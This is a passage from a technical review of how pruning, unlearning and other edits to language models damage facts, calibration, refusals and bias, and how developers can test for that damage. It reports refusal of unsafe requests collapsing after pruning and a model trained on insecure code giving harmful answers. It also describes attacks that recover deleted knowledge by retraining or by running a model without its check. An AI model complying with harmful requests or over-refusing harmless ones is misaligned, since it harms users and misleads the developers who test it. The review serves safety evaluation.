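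Their conclusion that compression largely preserves factual knowledge is too generous for this model. They base it on an average of MMLU and several tests that rely more on common sense. On MMLU alone, Llama fell from 61.4% to 40.6%, losing more than half its margin over guessing.

A lower internal score doesn't mean that the model gave users more false statements. In the most heavily damaged Llama model, the score on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 74 to 10, which is probably worse than guessing. This suggests that many of the answers were unusable rather than persuasive.

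The hallucination score is hard to interpret too. Three of its four parts come from HaluEval, a collection of examples that people or programs have labelled as hallucinated or not. These parts seem to test whether a model recognises invented content, not how much it invents. Llama's score on the question-answering part rose from 44 to 54 after pruning with Wanda, but the three parts have only 300 examples in total, which is too few to rule out chance.

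A broad drop in general ability gives developers some warning that a model has also become less truthful. Von Rad and colleagues ranked 17 combinations of model and compression method by how much general ability they retained, and compared this ranking with those for truthfulness, robustness, ethics and safety. The correlations were between 0.73 and 0.90 for truthfulness, robustness and ethics, where 1 means identical rankings, but −0.04 for safety.

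### When the model has a text to work from

Chrysostomou and colleagues reported in 2023 that pruned models hallucinated less than the originals when summarising a supplied text. This is consistent with the rise in false answers on TruthfulQA, because that test supplies no text and the model has to rely more on memory.

To answer a question about watermelon seeds correctly, a model has to recall the truth rather than repeat a popular myth. If pruning weakens its recall of facts, it may repeat the myth. To summarise a news article, the model only has to repeat what the article contains. Good recall can be a disadvantage here, because the model may add a minister's first name or a date that the article never mentioned. If pruning weakens that recall, the model may add less and copy more from the article.

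The later results from von Rad and colleagues fit this explanation, since pruning half the weights lowered the internal scores and left the external ones unchanged or slightly better. But the team didn't test summaries that the pruned models wrote. The advantage disappears when a model can no longer read well. Llama's external score fell by 16 points when Wanda removed two of every four weights, and Martra's pruned model did much worse on questions about a supplied passage.

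A summary can be faithful to its source and still be false, because the source may be wrong. Tests of summaries usually compare them with the source, so they miss errors copied from it. Pruning a model may reduce falsehoods when it only summarises reliable documents, but increase them when it answers medical questions from memory.

### Confident errors

The harm a false answer does also depends on the model's confidence. Suppose a clinic has a person check every answer for which a model's confidence is below 80%. Two models each get 10 answers in 100 wrong, but the first has 60% confidence in those ten and the second has 95%. The person can catch the first model's errors, while all ten of the second model's errors reach patients.

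A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, measured this after removing whole attention layers from five models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They removed up to 16 layers, starting with those that changed their input least, and sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence:

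calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Group b contains n_b of the n answers, and the bars denote the absolute value. If 60 answers have an average confidence of 0.9 and 45 are right, their accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. If the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.6 and 24 are right, their accuracy is also 0.6 and there is no gap. The calibration error is then 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

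Tropeano and colleagues found that calibration often got worse, and that it could change a lot while accuracy barely moved. For example, removing eight of Llama-2's 32 attention layers lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 74.2% on one set of school science questions and from 43.4% to 43.0% on a harder set. A developer who checked only accuracy could approve such a model without noticing that its confidence had become a poor indicator of when it was wrong.

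A higher calibration error can mean that a model has become either overconfident or underconfident. A model that is right 90% of the time with 70% confidence has the same error as one that is right 70% of the time with 90% confidence, but only overconfidence would let more errors past the clinic's check. The tests also measured only the probability of the chosen answer in multiple-choice questions and classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They didn't measure how certain a written explanation sounds.

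Removing whole layers to shrink a model is very different from removing a small subnetwork because of what it encodes. A mask trained to make the model's output probabilities more uniform should lower its confidence on the target facts, and a program that reads those probabilities could treat low confidence as a warning. But someone reading a chatbot's answer sees only the words, so they can't tell whether the model named a city with 5% confidence or 95%.

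## Can knowledge be removed with less damage?

Developers can probably remove knowledge with less damage if they plan for it before training. They confine the unwanted knowledge to a reserved set of weights during training, then switch those weights off. If the model is already trained, they can edit it more selectively, block a skill while the model runs, or retrain the model after a deletion. Researchers testing these methods have mostly measured lost knowledge and ability, and only the study of retraining also measured whether models still refused harmful requests.

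### Reserving weights before training

Anyone who deletes knowledge from an ordinary model first has to find it, and may pick parts that other knowledge depends on. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoid the search by deciding in advance where the knowledge will go. They call their method selective gradient masking. In their larger experiment, they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to make its knowledge of biology removable. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, and treated the training text in three ways:

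| Training text | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Articles labelled as biology | Updated | Used but not updated |
| A random 10% of other articles | Switched off | Updated |
| The remaining 90% | Updated | Updated |

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

In its simplest form, a training step changes each weight w by −η × ∂L/∂w, where L is the model's error and η sets the size of the step. For biology articles, the researchers calculate ∂L/∂w as usual, then replace it with zero for every weight outside the reserved set. Those weights still contribute to the prediction, but the training step doesn't change them.

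This should limit collateral damage. In an ordinary model, later layers adjust to whatever a neuron contributes, so deleting the neuron disturbs them. Here, the model learned to predict a tenth of the ordinary text with the reserved weights off, so removing them permanently should disturb it much less. The removal should also be more thorough, because articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights.

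The method can work even on biology text that nobody labelled. Once the reserved weights respond to biology, they also help to predict an unlabelled passage about cells, so the rest of the model has less error to correct and learns less from the passage. Researchers call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues found signs of it when they measured how strongly each text would change each set of weights. Unlabelled text of the unwanted kind would mainly change the reserved set.

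### When the labels are wrong

Shilov and colleagues tested absorption on a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, from which they wanted to delete Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled and calculated:

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens)

When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the 144 million, so the leakage was 0.7%. Leakage stayed at or below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Filtering out the labelled text and training normally on the rest would give a leakage of 100% by definition.

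Larger models leaked less, though the largest had only 64 million weights. A language is also easier to remove than a field like biology, because Spanish has many words that never appear in English, while biology and medicine share most of their vocabulary.

For side effects, labeling harmless text as dangerous matters more than missing dangerous text. If a classifier flags a harmless article, the article trains only the reserved weights, and deleting those weights removes whatever the model learned from it. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the dangerous text, but only 44% of what it flags is dangerous. Filtering would discard the same harmless text, so both methods have this problem.

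### What the biology deletion cost

To put the losses on a common scale, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted a curve of the form loss = αC^(−β), where C is the amount of computation. They then worked out how much less computation an ordinary model would need to perform as badly as the edited one. The table compares masking with two kinds of filtering. The narrow filter removes biology articles, and the broad filter also removes articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

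| Test articles | Narrow filter | Broad filter | Masking and deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filtered models improved on general subjects because the saved computation went to training on additional general text. The masked model had a modest loss of 5% on these subjects (the paper also gives this as 6%).

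The 38% figure is more worrying. Medicine, chemistry and the environment were not targets, yet the model's knowledge of them is about equal to that of an ordinary model trained with 38% less computation. Some loss is unavoidable, since training on biology helps a model predict articles about medicine. But leaving out the biology articles caused a loss equivalent to only 7% less computation. Shilov and colleagues note that masking removed more biology than either filter and spared the neighbouring subjects more than the broad one. That is useful for keeping a model from helping with a weapon, but a hospital might prefer the narrow filter.

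Damage also looks larger when measured in computation than in accuracy. If β were 0.1, 38% less computation would raise the model's loss by only about 5%. The experiment doesn't show which medical facts would account for the increase, because the researchers measured only how well the model predicts text. They say their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous capabilities.

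Even before the reserved weights were deleted, the model lacked much of the biology, and its penalty on biology was already 85%. This is a problem for Shilov and colleagues' suggestion that a developer could keep two versions of a model, a complete one for trusted biologists and a reduced one for everyone else. They got closer to this by reserving 256 neurons per layer and letting biology text change some shared weights, which gave a biology penalty of 30% before the deletion and 88% after it.

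The deletion was hard to undo. When the researchers retrained the model on a mix of biology and other text, it needed 92 million tokens of biology to match an ordinary model, the same number as after broad filtering. A model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations on hazardous text, needed 13 million.

None of these tests covered ethical side effects. The models had no training in refusing requests, and the researchers did not measure toxicity or bias. In principle, the method could protect good behaviour as well as knowledge if developers included examples of it in the text on which they switch off the reserved weights. But most safety training takes place after this stage, and nobody has shown that the refusals a chatbot learns then wouldn't depend on the reserved weights.

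### Gradient routing and its successors

Selective gradient masking refines a method that Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024). The older method also controls which weights learn from which text, but it blocks the training signal at the activations, and only in some layers. This disturbs training more and lets more of the unwanted knowledge reach other weights. When Shilov and colleagues tried the older method on Wikipedia, the fully trained model was roughly as good as a model only 20% of the way through training on filtered text.

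In their largest experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 700 million weights and routed 20 words or pieces of words, such as "virus", "vaccine" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. They then deleted those neurons and retrained the model for 32 steps on general text. To see how easily the knowledge would return, they trained it for 20 more steps on two examples of virology text. The table shows how much the loss had risen at two points.

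| Stage | Virology text | General text |
|---|---|---|
| After the deletion | +1.687 | +1.939 |
| After all the retraining | +0.182 | +0.032 |

The last row is a good result. In perplexity terms, the model was about 20% worse on virology, even though it had just been trained on it, and 3% worse on general text. The gap remained when the researchers left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than those words.

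But the deletion alone did more damage, raising perplexity on general text sevenfold. The final figures therefore depend on a later repair, without which the model would be badly broken. Selective gradient masking needs less repair because the model was trained to work without the reserved part, although Shilov and colleagues also made a small correction to their models' word probabilities before measuring the losses.

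Another experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggests that absorption itself can cause side effects. They routed a single word, "California", to one of the numbers that a model passes between layers. That number also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they hadn't routed. Absorbing "Sacramento" helps if the goal is to remove everything about California, but absorbing "Oregon" could mean losing facts about a different state. The researchers used the number to steer the model and didn't test what deleting it would do.

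Later work has tried the idea on larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a separate module for each kind of sensitive knowledge, so that a developer can switch each one on or off for different users. They tested models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, says it hasn't applied the method to any Claude model, that the tests measured only text prediction, and that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) covers models with 8 and 32 billion weights, but it targets bad habits that a model picks up during further training, not knowledge.

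All the methods that reserve weights from the start require developers to know in advance what they will want to remove. Developers can plan for virology, for example, but not for a request next year to delete someone's home address.

### More selective edits to finished models

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) try to make further training of an existing model more selective. CIR deletes no part of the model, so it is only indirectly relevant to the warning by Bayazit and colleagues, but it targets the same cause of damage, which is that different facts share internal patterns.

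Suppose a developer trains a model to forget that the capital of France is Paris by making "Paris" a less likely answer. This could weaken the link between France and Paris, but it could also weaken the model's grasp of the word "capital". Sondej and Yang compared the weight changes that would suppress different facts in Llama-3.2-1B. The change for the capital of Spain was 84% similar to the one for the capital of France, while the changes for the fact about France stated in German and Portuguese were only 54% and 4% similar. By this measure, the training would affect a fact about Spain more than a translation of the fact it was meant to remove. The changes for unrelated facts, such as what diamonds contain, were around 8% similar.

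The reason lies in how training changes a table of weights. If a is the list of numbers coming in and g is the gradient at the output, one step changes the table by −η g aᵀ. When a different text later sends in the list b, the output shifts by:

−η g (a · b)

The shift is large whenever a and b overlap. For example, let France be a = (2, 1, 0) and Spain be b = (2, 0, 1), where the first number represents what all sentences about capitals share. Then a · a is 5 and a · b is 4, so the edit affects Spain 80% as much as France.

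CIR removes what the facts have in common before it calculates the change. It first subtracts the part of a that lies along m, the average activation scaled to length 1, and then the parts along the main patterns of variation p₁, p₂ and so on:

a′ = a − (a · m)m

a_clean = a′ − Σ (a′ · pᵢ)pᵢ

In the example, removing the shared first number leaves a_clean = (0, 1, 0). This overlaps with France by 1 and with Spain by 0, so the edit no longer affects Spain. The subtraction applies only when calculating the edit, so it doesn't change the model's own activations. Sondej and Yang removed the average and about 24 patterns from the activations, and the average and about 36 patterns from the gradients. They recalculated these averages and patterns after every pass through the data.

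CIR's developers tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with questions about hazardous biology and computer security, and claim that it disrupted general performance 30 times less than earlier methods. That figure is the ratio of the limits they set, not a measurement of how much damage each method has to do. They stopped CIR once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but let it rise by 3% for the two earlier methods, Circuit Breakers and Gradient Difference, because under the stricter limit those methods lowered accuracy on the dangerous questions by one percentage point at most. CIR does seem to remove much more knowledge for the same small amount of damage.

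Sondej and Yang also retrained the models on other hazardous facts to see whether the forgotten ones would return. Measured after this retraining, CIR had reduced accuracy in biology by 80 times as much as the best competitor. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so the competitor reduced it by at most 1.25 points. The ratio therefore reflects how badly the competitor failed as well as how well CIR worked.

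Loss on Wikipedia text is a weak test of factual damage, even with a strict limit on how much it may rise. Bayazit and colleagues' mask trained without the control-fact term badly damaged factual knowledge but raised this loss by only about 0.15%. A 0.1% limit would have narrowly caught the damage, and a 3% limit would have missed it. To show that CIR spares ordinary biology, someone would still need to test an edited model on ordinary biology questions.

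Ethical side effects are an open question too. CIR assumes that patterns shared by many texts are irrelevant to the target. Sondej and Yang say that this works for facts, which are fairly rare, but less well for tendencies such as deceptiveness, which may appear in patterns common to many texts, so the method in its current form is a poor choice for removing toxic habits. The same assumption might help protect a model's good habits, but the model Sondej and Yang used had no safety training that CIR could damage, and they did not test for offensive output.

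### Blocking a skill while the model runs

Developers can also intervene while the model runs, without removing any weights. KnowBias, for example, amplifies the neurons involved in recognising bias. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) proposes two ways to suppress a whole skill, such as mathematics, Python programming or a language.

Their first method, Neuron Adjust, measures how strongly each neuron usually responds to questions that need the unwanted skill (average μ_f, standard deviation σ_f) and to questions that need a skill worth keeping (μ_r and σ_r). If a neuron's value v looks more typical of the unwanted skill, the method usually replaces it with:

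new v = μ_r − σ_r (v − μ_f) / σ_f

Suppose a neuron's average activation is 4 on code (standard deviation 1) and 1 on mathematics (standard deviation 0.5). A value of 5 is one standard deviation above the average for code. The formula turns it into 0.5, which is one standard deviation below the average for mathematics. The neuron stays active at a level that suits mathematics, whereas ablation would silence it for both.

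The other method, Key Space Detection, blocks the question altogether. It checks whether every neuron j in a layer has an activation kⱼ close to its average for the unwanted skill:

|kⱼ − μⱼ| < α σⱼ for all j

If so, the system stops and replies "Your query is not valid." In Llama-3-8B, α = 15 caught nearly all the mathematics questions and none of the programming ones. Values above 20 began to catch programming questions too.

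Li and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 70 billion weights. In most tasks, Key Space Detection lowered scores on the unwanted skill by more than 80%, and on MMLU and the other skills by less than 10%. Neuron Adjust was less precise. Using it to remove German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic from Llama-3-8B also made the model noticeably worse at one or more of the other languages. Li and colleagues report the best of three runs, so typical results may be a little worse.

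Deletion did much more harm in the same tests. When Li and colleagues tried to remove programming while keeping mathematics, using Pochinkov and Schoots's selective pruning method, the models produced nonsense after losing 0.01% of their neurons. The researchers suspect that the two skills share neurons. The method did remove mathematics while keeping programming.

Key Space Detection has a big advantage over every method that changes the model, because questions outside the blocked region get exactly the same answers as before, including facts, refusals and judgements of bias. Blocked questions get an obvious refusal rather than a false answer.

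The method could still block questions it shouldn't. Mathematics problems and Python exercises are easy to tell apart, but the tests don't show whether it would block a nurse's question about a dose, which is partly arithmetic. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method could damage abilities they didn't test, and they didn't test ethical behaviour. The method also leaves the knowledge in the model. Anyone who has a copy can run the model without the check, so the method can't satisfy a legal duty to delete data.

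### Retraining after a deletion

A more common remedy is to accept the damage and repair it by further training. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works in four small chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. They removed between an eighth and a quarter of each model's layers to make it smaller, then retrained it on up to 4.48 million tokens, with answers generated by the original model.

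The table shows the share of its original score that each model kept after pruning and after the longest retraining. Function calling means using another program correctly, for example by sending a weather service the right city.

| Ability | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0% → 90% | 0% → 62% | 5% → 77% | 4% → 98% |
| School mathematics | 7% → 58% | 0% → 29% | 6% → 34% | 2% → 37% |
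| Following instructions | 43% → 70% | 20% → 59% | 33% → 77% | 66% → 73% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 76% → 115% | 57% → 67% | 87% → 94% | 72% → 80% |

Function calling recovered well, perhaps because much of it is formatting. Mathematics recovered slowly and was still improving when training ended. Its recovery was only partial even though the models trained on problems from the same collection as the test, so it could be smaller on other problems.

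Guessing earns 25% on MMLU, so the raw scores overstate how much knowledge the models kept. Llama scored only 32% before pruning, so its apparent full recovery is weak evidence that it regained its knowledge. Qwen's results are more informative because it started at 58%. Pruning left it with about 24% of its margin above guessing, and retraining raised that to about 42%. The incomplete recovery makes sense, because a few million tokens of exercises can't cover everything a model learned from trillions of tokens of text.

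Dhoka and colleagues also tested refusals, using 100 unsafe requests and 100 harmless ones that sound unsafe. The original models refused 66% to 97% of the unsafe requests, and the pruned models refused 29% to 51%. After retraining, refusals depended on the training data. Qwen originally refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. When a sixth of the retraining data consisted of safety examples, it went back to refusing about half the harmless requests. When a planning program chose a mixture with no safety examples, it refused only 50% of the unsafe requests and 6% of the harmless ones.

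The usual safety score would have hidden the difference, because it averages the share of unsafe requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered. The original Qwen scores (97 + 49) / 2 = 73, and the version retrained without safety examples scores (50 + 94) / 2 = 72. A developer looking only at this score would see almost no change, even though the retrained model complied with half the unsafe requests instead of 3%. Dhoka and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were harmful, and a damaged small model may not give very useful ones.

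The experiment doesn't show how much retraining would repair after a small deletion aimed at particular content. It does suggest that developers should include examples of both refusing and helping in the repair data, since neither behavior reliably comes back by itself.

Retraining is riskier when the deletion was meant to remove knowledge, because it can bring that knowledge back. Lo and colleagues saw this happen when the training data contained it. Dhoka and colleagues had the original model write the practice answers, which could have the same effect, because that model still has the knowledge and may include it in its answers.

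Leaving the target out of the retraining data may not be enough to prevent this. Sondej and Yang cite an experiment by Deeb and Roger (2024), who recovered supposedly unlearned facts by training models on completely different facts. Sondej and Yang argue that the unlearning had mostly broken general patterns, which any similar text can repair. In 50 of their own unlearning runs, retraining did not restore what a model had forgotten before its loss on ordinary text rose by 0.1%, but it restored most of what the model forgot after that. If this holds for deletions too, retraining to repair heavy collateral damage is likely to restore the target as well.

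## What should be checked before an edited model is used where errors are costly?

A developer should compare the edited model with the original on facts related and unrelated to the edit's target, on which requests it refuses, and on the tasks it will be used for. Predictions of side effects made before the edit can help the developer decide what to test, but they aren't accurate enough to replace testing. For some uses, the law may also require a new assessment of the edited model.

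### Predicting the damage

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tried to predict, before running unlearning, which knowledge it would damage. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten domains and drew ten sets of 50 passages from each. They made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct unlearn each of the 100 sets, using three training methods. After each run, they measured perplexity on the target passages, other passages from the same domain, and passages from the other nine domains.

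For every model and method, average damage was greatest on the target and smallest in the other domains. The harshest method, gradient ascent, trains a model to predict the target passages worse and has no term to protect anything else. The table shows its effect on Llama, including accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the passages.

| Passages | Perplexity multiplied by | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
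|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same domain | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other domains | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Perplexity rose much less in the other domains than in the target's own, but the number of correct answers fell nearly as much. A developer who tested only neighbouring subjects would miss most of the affected knowledge. The other two methods, NPO and UNDIAL, raised perplexity on the target much less, by 5 to 65%, but Su and colleagues didn't run the multiple-choice test on them.

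To forecast the damage, they defined a ratio for each pair of target set and test set:

ρ = log(test perplexity after / before) / log(target perplexity after / before)

If perplexity rises fivefold on the target and doubles on the test set, ρ is log 2 / log 5, or 0.43. A value of 0 means no collateral damage, and 1 means as much damage as on the target.

They then trained programs to predict ρ from 80 measurements of the two sets of text, such as their length, variety and similarity in meaning. The best single predictor was the distance between the two sets on a numerical map of meaning, where texts about similar things lie close together. The farther apart the sets were, the less damage there was on the test set.

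Su and colleagues tried three kinds of forecasting program on each model and method. If a developer chose whichever did best on the nine domains used for training and applied it to the tenth, its forecasts would explain between 50% and 87% of the variation in damage, depending on the model and method. One program explained 87% of the variation on familiar subjects but only 26% on a new one, so good results in the first case don't guarantee good forecasts in the second.

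It is also unclear how well the forecasts rank the risks. For gradient ascent, the paper gives a rank correlation (1 is a perfect ranking) of 0.93 in one place and 0.54 for Llama in another, apparently under the same test conditions. For UNDIAL, the figures are 0.86 to 0.90 and 0.59. Even if the lower figures are right, the forecasts would help a developer decide what to test first, but they would not be accurate enough to justify skipping a test.

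The forecasts save work only for a developer who makes many similar edits, because each program was trained on the results of 90 earlier unlearning runs. A developer planning a single edit can use the simpler finding about distance and test most thoroughly the subjects closest in meaning to the removed material. Su and colleagues warn that perplexity, which they used to measure nearly all the damage, can miss changes in refusals, calibration and correctness.

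### Finding side effects nobody listed

A test can only detect the loss of knowledge it covers. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, tried to find side effects without deciding in advance what to look for. Their method, MNEME, compares the activations of the original and the edited model on the same general text, in four steps:

1. Run about 200 million tokens of web pages, books or chats through both models and record the activations in layer 14.
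2. Train an extra network, called a cross-coder, to represent both models' activations as combinations of the same features.
3. Find the features that became weaker or stronger after the edit.
4. Have a language model describe each of these features from the texts that activate it most, then sort the descriptions into subjects.

If z_j is the strength of feature j on a piece of text, the cross-coder approximates the two models' activations as:

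original ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ...

edited ≈ z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + ...

Each cross-coder feature has one pattern for the original model (d_j) and one for the edited model (e_j). If d_j has length 1 and e_j has length 0.1, the edited model has nearly lost that feature. The cross-coders had roughly 100,000 features, enough to separate "statistical significance" from statistics in general.

Kassem and colleagues used RMU to make three models unlearn hazardous science, then checked whether the subjects MNEME flagged matched those in which MMLU scores had fallen. MNEME was 92% to 98% accurate, compared with 47% for random guessing. GPT-4o was also much less accurate than MNEME when it predicted the affected subjects from the topic of the edit alone.

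The high accuracy in these results doesn't by itself show how often MNEME raised false alarms. In another experiment, on a model trained to write insecure code, the baselines' scores suggest that the model had got worse at every subject tested. If so, a tool that flagged every subject would have scored 100%.

MNEME seems most useful when the side effects are surprising. Training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. MNEME identified 68% of these harmful behaviours, while GPT-4o correctly guessed 28% of them. But when training on ordinary instructions weakened a model's safety, GPT-4o did slightly better (94% against 93%), probably because researchers had already written about that effect.

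Kassem and colleagues acknowledge that general text may reveal little about rare abilities. A feature for an uncommon disease might hardly ever activate in the sample. They also note that MNEME finds correlations and can't prove that the edit caused a particular loss. MNEME is therefore a good way to find extra subjects to test, but even if it finds no other changes, there may still be some.

### Which changes count as damage?

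Developers often train a model further after an edit, which makes it hard to tell damage from useful learning. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in models that must keep deleted facts suppressed while learning new tasks.

Their method rehearses an attack. It briefly trains a copy of the model on the deleted facts and records the resulting weight change, Δ. It then adds Δ to the model they want to protect, and trains that model to keep the facts suppressed anyway. A second loss term keeps its answers on other facts close to those of a reference model. The reference can be the model before the change or the same model with Δ added:

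L_before = D(f(x, θ₀) ‖ f(x, θ + Δ))

L_matched = D(f(x, θ₀ + Δ) ‖ f(x, θ + Δ))

θ₀ is the weights of the unlearned model, θ is the weights of the protected model, and D is the same measure of difference that Bayazit and colleagues used for their masks. L_before treats everything that Δ changed as damage, including harmless learning. In L_matched, both models have received Δ, so its effects largely cancel and the term penalises only what the protection added.

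The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B on facts about fictional authors. The last column shows the model's accuracy at sorting news articles after training on that task.

| Version | Facts kept | Deleted facts recovered after an attack | News sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned, no protection | 89.4 | 45.4 | 82.0 |
| Protected, reference without Δ | 93.1 | 23.9 | 78.9 |
| Protected, reference with Δ | 92.9 | 25.0 | 85.2 |

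The two protected versions kept almost the same facts and resisted the attack about equally well, but one was 6 points worse at a new task. A developer who tested only retained facts would have no reason to prefer the better version. Li and colleagues found a similar gap on a second set of facts and in a second model.

If an edited model is trained further before use, it should be compared with the original model after the same training. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions about drugs correctly, an edit lowers this to 66%, and training on a hospital's documents then raises it to 72%. The final model scores 2 percentage points higher than the original did, but if the original would have reached 77% with the same training, the edit lowered the final score by 5 points.

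After a bias edit, some differences from the original are intended, so the developer should judge both models against correct answers where these exist.

### Do these tools work for deletion?

Researchers developed all three tools for models changed by further training, and none of the three papers tests a model with deleted neurons or weights. The tools could still be useful, though probably with some changes.

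Distance in meaning may predict damage from deletion less well than damage from training, because unrelated facts can share neurons. But the forecasting method doesn't require the edit to be a training run, so someone could train the forecaster on the results of many deletions instead.

MNEME should work on a deletion if the developer compares activations at a layer after the last deletion. Activations in layer 14 depend only on the layers up to that point, so deleting neurons in layer 20 leaves them unchanged, and a comparison at layer 14 would find no difference. Bayazit and colleagues masked only the upper half of their models, which in a 32-layer model starts after layer 14.

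A matched reference is the easiest principle to apply in ordinary tests, since it requires only that the edited model and the reference model receive the same further training. Li and colleagues replay the recorded weight change because two models trained separately diverge even on the same data. In an ordinary test, training each model several times would show how much of the difference between them comes from this divergence.

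### A test plan

The plan below combines checks that researchers have run and inferences from their results. Nobody has shown that passing all the checks makes an edited model safe. The plan leaves out perplexity on ordinary text because that measure can stay nearly the same while a model loses many facts.

| Check | What to measure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Near and distant facts | Correct answers on the target's subject, neighbouring subjects and unrelated ones | Su and colleagues found losses at every distance after unlearning. Applying this to deletion is an inference. |
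| Rare facts | Correct answers on facts that few texts mention | Inference from Merullo and colleagues' results |
| True facts close to a stereotype | Answers that should still differ between groups | Veloso and Schütze did this after deleting neurons. |
| Toxicity and refusals | Offensive output, refusals of harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones, scored separately | Orgad and colleagues tested refusals after deleting weights for harmful answers. Testing them after other deletions is an inference. |
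| Abstention | Right answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance | Fu and colleagues did this after pruning for size. Using it for small deletions is an inference. |
| Calibration | Errors among the model's most confident answers | Tropeano and colleagues measured calibration after removing layers. Focusing on confident errors is an inference. |
| Random deletion | Damage from deleting the same number of random parts | Bayazit and colleagues did this. |
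| Several seeds | Damage from repeated searches for the parts to delete | Bayazit and colleagues did this. |
| The deployer's own tasks | Errors on real work, judged by people who do that work | Inference from Ma and colleagues' finding that bias depends on context |
| A way back | Time needed to withdraw the edited model and restore a safe service | Inference |

Comparing the edited model with one that has had the same number of random neurons deleted helps explain the damage. If the random deletion does just as much harm, the amount deleted is probably the cause, and a smaller deletion may help. If it does little harm, the chosen neurons probably also support other knowledge. The comparison doesn't show how much damage is acceptable, because the edited model has lost the same number of correct answers whatever the cause.

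Repeating the search gives the developer several edited models, but users will get only one. The developer should run the full set of tests on that model, because an average over all the models could hide serious damage in it. If the developer picks the model with the best scores, some of its lead will be luck, so the developer should test it again on new questions that were not used to choose it.

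### An example: a bias edit to a medical assistant

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant recommends weaker pain relief for a broken wrist when the patient is a woman. To correct this, its developer deletes the 50 neurons that contribute most to the difference.

The developer first writes down what the edit should and shouldn't change. For example, after an edit meant to reduce sex bias, a man and a woman with the same injury should get the same advice, but a pregnant patient should still get different advice about ibuprofen, which is generally unsafe late in pregnancy. The test therefore needs pairs of case notes in which the patient's sex is irrelevant and pairs in which sex or pregnancy matters. A bias test with only the first kind can miss lost knowledge.

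The tests should cover nearby facts, such as other conditions and drugs that affect women and men differently. They should also cover distant topics, such as antibiotics, infections and calculating a dose from a patient's weight, since several kinds of deletion have made models worse at arithmetic. Some questions should be about rare diseases and rarely used drugs. If staff use the assistant with step-by-step reasoning switched on, the tests should too, because Elhelo and colleagues found that side effects can be larger in that mode.

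The original and edited models should answer the same questions, so that the developer can count the answers that changed. Suppose the original gets 780 of 1,000 medical questions right and the edited model gets 760. If each model had answered a different random set of 1,000 questions, that gap of 2 percentage points could easily be chance. But if both answered the same questions, and 30 answers went from right to wrong while 10 went from wrong to right, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about once in 450 tests.

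Someone with medical training should then read the 30 lost answers. They may be about scattered minor details, or a dozen may concern drugs in pregnancy. Releasing the model would be reckless in the second case, even though the average score is the same in both.

The assistant should also answer in its own words and be allowed to say that it isn't sure. Doctors can sort the answers into right, wrong and abstained. If staff will check only low-confidence answers, the developer should also count the high-confidence answers that are wrong.

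The developer can test the edited model's refusals with requests for help in harming a patient and with ordinary questions that sound similar, such as one about the highest safe dose of morphine. The deletion could make the model less likely to refuse the harmful requests or more likely to refuse the ordinary questions. People should also read the model's summaries of notes about patients from different groups, because an automatic toxicity score may miss offensive output that is politely worded, such as a description of a patient as exaggerating her pain.

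An edited model that makes no dangerous errors on 300 representative questions could still have a true rate of dangerous errors as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a hospital that asks the model 5,000 questions a month, that would mean up to 50 dangerous answers. Showing that the rate is much lower would take thousands of test questions, so the hospital could first run the edited model on real questions without showing its answers to staff.

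The hospital should keep the original weights and practise switching back to them. But switching back would also restore the original model's bias of recommending weaker pain relief for women, so for questions about pain relief it may be better to switch the assistant off. Keeping the original is also a problem when the edit was meant to erase personal data or dangerous knowledge, because anyone with access to the old copy could recover what the developer removed.

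### The EU's AI Act

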